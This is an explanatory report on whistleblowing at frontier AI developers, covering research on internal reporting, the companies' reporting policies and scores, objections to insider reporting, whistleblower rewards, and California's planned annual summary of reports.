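AI developers also have fewer potential witnesses than banks or hospital chains. Suppose each person who knows about a breach has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 92 percent. If only five people on an evaluation team know, it is 23 percent. Insider reporting may therefore expose a smaller share of breaches at AI developers, even if their employees are just as willing to speak.

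### Whether internal reports prevent trouble

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stubben and Welch analysed nearly two million reports that employees made internally at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more internal reports later had fewer government fines and material lawsuits, and paid smaller amounts. In a 2018 *Harvard Business Review* article on the research, they estimated that a company whose use of its reporting system was one standard deviation above average had 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits over three years and paid 20.4 percent less in settlements.

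A high number of reports may therefore be a sign of a healthy company. But the study doesn't prove that the reports prevented lawsuits, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. The study would also be hard to repeat at AI developers, because there are only a handful of them and the number of reports from a safety team might rise from three one year to five the next by chance.

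AIWI's *AI Companies*, a page from a campaign to get developers to publish their policies, cites an EQS survey of more than 1,200 companies. A third of the companies that had lost money through misconduct had uncovered over 80 percent of the losses through their reporting channels. EQS sells software for such channels, so it has an interest in the result.

People who eventually go to the authorities have usually tried their employer first. According to AIWI, three-quarters of those who received SEC awards in 2021 had done so. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) also cites research that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. It adds that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation, but the figure alone doesn't show this. If nine in ten whistleblowers report internally,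 they would make up nine in ten retaliation cases even if both routes were equally risky.

### What AI insiders and experts say

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers and ran an anonymous survey in 2025. It concluded that a large share of them didn't know about or understand their company's reporting system, and that some suspected reporting would be useless or even a trap. One person expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures.

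These answers show that such fears exist, but not how common they are. AIWI's published accounts give no sample size, and people who distrust their employer may be more likely to talk to a whistleblower group. AIWI also campaigns for stronger protections.

A newer survey, which AIWI developed with Coventry University, is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks what concerns they could raise, what stops them and which reporting channels they know about. Respondents don't have to name their employer, so AIWI tries to detect impostors with questions that only people in the industry could easily answer. AIWI will not rank the companies. The results should be more useful than a few quotations, though the employees who volunteer may not be representative of their colleagues.

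AIWI has also reviewed six cases in which the whistleblower's identity is known. All six tried internal channels before reporting externally, and AIWI finds that some change at the company followed each time. Shane Jones, for example, warned that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures. Microsoft kept the product on sale but updated some of its safety features. These findings are encouraging, but a review of well-known cases will miss most of the people whose reports went nowhere, and it can't show whether the companies would have made the changes anyway.

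Experts tend to rate whistleblower protection highly. Koivula and Koch cite a study that lists it among the most effective ways to reduce risks from AI. But these ratings are predictions, because no frontier AI law has yet produced enough cases to measure how well the protection works.

### What the companies promise

Most insiders report internally first, so a developer's internal policy determines what happens to most reports. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compared the policies of nine developers, using public documents and the companies' survey answers up to 3 June 2026. The table draws on the index, on OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) and, for xAI, on the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

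| Developer | Is the policy public? | Who may report or has protection | Who handles reports | Are results public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Employees, interns, contractors and others who provide services | Compliance team, with HR or security staff for misconduct | No |
| Anthropic | Only for breaches of its safety framework | Current and former employees, contractors, suppliers, research partners | A reporting function with its own AI experts | No |
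| Google DeepMind | No, but Google's code of conduct is | Employees and the extended workforce | Several channels named in the code | No |
| Meta | No, only a summary in its code of conduct | Current and former employees, contractors, suppliers, research partners | For AI risks, planned rules name a governance team, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk | No |
| xAI | No | Employees | Legal or compliance department | No |

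All five companies say that the people who handle reports can start an investigation without management's approval, even one into senior managers. Outsiders can't check this, because none of the five publishes how many reports it receives or what happens to them. A 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, which AIWI cites, found that 54 percent published such figures.

The institute rated each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria. Anthropic scored 5.7 overall, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The differences between the top three mean little. OpenAI got zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although its policy describes a line that lets staff exchange messages with the Compliance team anonymously. Full marks on that criterion would raise its overall score to about 5.6.

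A good score is also weak evidence of how a company treats its critics. Meta's policy scored fairly well, but the Future of Life Institute notes that the company is enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. OpenAI had the most detailed public policy of the five when it dismissed three safety staff in October.

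### How OpenAI's policy would treat a missing test

OpenAI's policy separates misconduct reports from "AI Safety Concerns". For misconduct, the company aims to confirm receipt within two business days, assign an investigator and give an update within 30 days. It may also check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing a case. For safety concerns, the Compliance team asks experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team can pass the concern to senior leaders or a board committee, but under the policy this process is not a formal investigation.

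A report that nobody ran the biological-weapons test could be handled as either a safety concern or misconduct. The policy lists failure to follow OpenAI's safety framework as a safety concern, but it lists violations of AI safety law, and intentional violations of the company's safety policies, as misconduct. California requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so skipping a promised test should count as misconduct. An employee would be wise to say so in the report and mention any sign that managers skipped the test on purpose, because the Compliance team might otherwise treat the matter as a difference of opinion.

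A separate track for safety concerns is reasonable in itself, because an investigator can find out whether a test took place but is the wrong person to decide whether a model is safe enough.

AIWI made 13 recommendations after reviewing the previous version of OpenAI's policy, and found that the new version fully or partly addressed 8 of them. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations. The new policy still has no appeal process and commits to only one update within 30 days, while SB 53 requires monthly updates for the reports it covers. AIWI also doubts that employees could enforce the policy's promises in court, because American employment contracts usually let a company dismiss staff at will.

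Anthropic first published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Anthropic now also lets staff ask informally whether something might break its safety framework, which could help people who aren't sure. A broader policy on breaches of law remains internal.

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company responded to AIWI's campaign for openness with a cease-and-desist letter.

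### Objections to insider reporting

Some employees will make false or self-serving reports, as critics worry, perhaps to protect themselves before a bad performance review. In the year to September 2024, the SEC received about 25,000 whistleblower tips, more than 14,000 of them from just two people. But sorting these tips is mostly an administrative problem, and an agency can quickly discard a tip that names no document, date or duty. A selfish motive doesn't make a report false. Someone who hopes to embarrass a manager can still have the job records that prove a test never ran, which is why Ganz and Koch want the law to protect reports whatever the motive.

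The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against bills with whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets, though Anthropic later endorsed SB 53. Confidential reports to a regulator largely avoid that risk. The risk also gives companies no reason to keep their reporting policies private, because those policies contain no technical secrets.

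Joshua Achiam warned in response to the "Right to Warn" letter that reporting could make internal debate less candid. This is harder to judge, and nobody appears to have measured how outside reports affect discussions at AI developers. But the insiders AIWI quotes already hold back because they fear their employer. Stubben and Welch found that companies that received many internal reports did better in later years, which offers some reassurance about that kind of reporting.

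The most serious objection is that an agency may not understand the reports it receives. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, began warning the SEC in 2000 that Bernard Madoff's investment returns were impossible, and later sent it a detailed list of reasons. The SEC did not detect the fraud before Madoff confessed in 2008. Its inspector general later blamed inexperienced staff, who never properly checked with outside parties whether Madoff's trades took place.

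AI agencies could repeat this failure, particularly if a report depends on a dispute about how to test a model. Ganz and Koch therefore want every agency that receives AI reports to have technical experts or ready access to them. California is still building that capacity, and the AI Office has few people for its workload. But the Madoff case shows that a basic check of records can matter more than expertise. For example, an official who doesn't understand biology can still ask for a results file and notice that it doesn't exist.

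### Paying for information

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. By September 2024 it had paid over $2.2 billion to 444 people. Koivula and Koch write that the programme has led to more than $6.3 billion in sanctions, although the SEC might have uncovered some of those cases without a tip.

Dyck and colleagues provide the best argument for rewards. They found that employees exposed a higher share of frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can earn rewards, and found no sign that rewards increased frivolous lawsuits. Rewards could matter even more in AI, where a dismissed employee may lose shares worth over $1 million. But in 2014 Britain's financial regulators advised against copying the American schemes, partly because they saw no evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of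 reports.

Critics also fear that rewards will lead people to bypass their employer, or to let a breach grow to earn a larger award. The SEC award figures suggest that most people still try their employer first. Delay is more worrying for AI than for accounting fraud, where it may cost investors money, because an employee who waits six months to report a dangerous model may be too late to prevent harm.

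A percentage reward would also produce strange results under the current AI laws. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a single violation would not exceed the SEC's threshold. Without that threshold, the reward would be $100,000 to $300,000, about what a typical Anthropic engineer receives in shares each year. In the EU, a developer with €20 billion in yearly turnover could face a fine of €600 million, and the same percentages would give the insider €60 million to €180 million. An insider who warned of a danger that breaks no law would receive nothing under either system, because there would be no fine to share.

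The AI Office pays no rewards, according to AIWI. A fund that replaced lost salary and shares might suit AI better than rewards, because it would remove much of the financial deterrent without letting insiders gain more from a large fine than from an early warning. It could also cover reports of dangers. But somebody would have to pay for it and decide which reports deserved support before a court had ruled on them.

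### California's first summary

From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of reports from covered employees. The first will provide a rare official figure on how often safety staff at frontier developers contact a state authority.

The total number of reports in the summary will be easy to misread. Six reports may come from six people describing the same missing test or from one person describing six separate problems. If there are no reports, staff may have had nothing to report or may not have trusted the hotline. An increase the following year could mean that developers behaved worse or that employees became more confident about reporting.

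The summary will omit many reports. It includes only those from covered employees, a group that late amendments to the bill narrowed (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). It would probably not include a recruiter who told the attorney general about a false risk report, an engineer who wrote to the AI Office, or a tester who used the company's own channel.

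Ganz and Koch recommend that authorities publish how many cases they received, how long they took and how each one ended. The outcomes would be the most useful because they could show employees that speaking up had achieved something. For example, the attorney general might announce that two of six reports had led to a subpoena and one to a corrected safety document. But with so few companies and covered employees, even that much detail might reveal who had made a report, so the state may have to combine several years of figures before publishing them.
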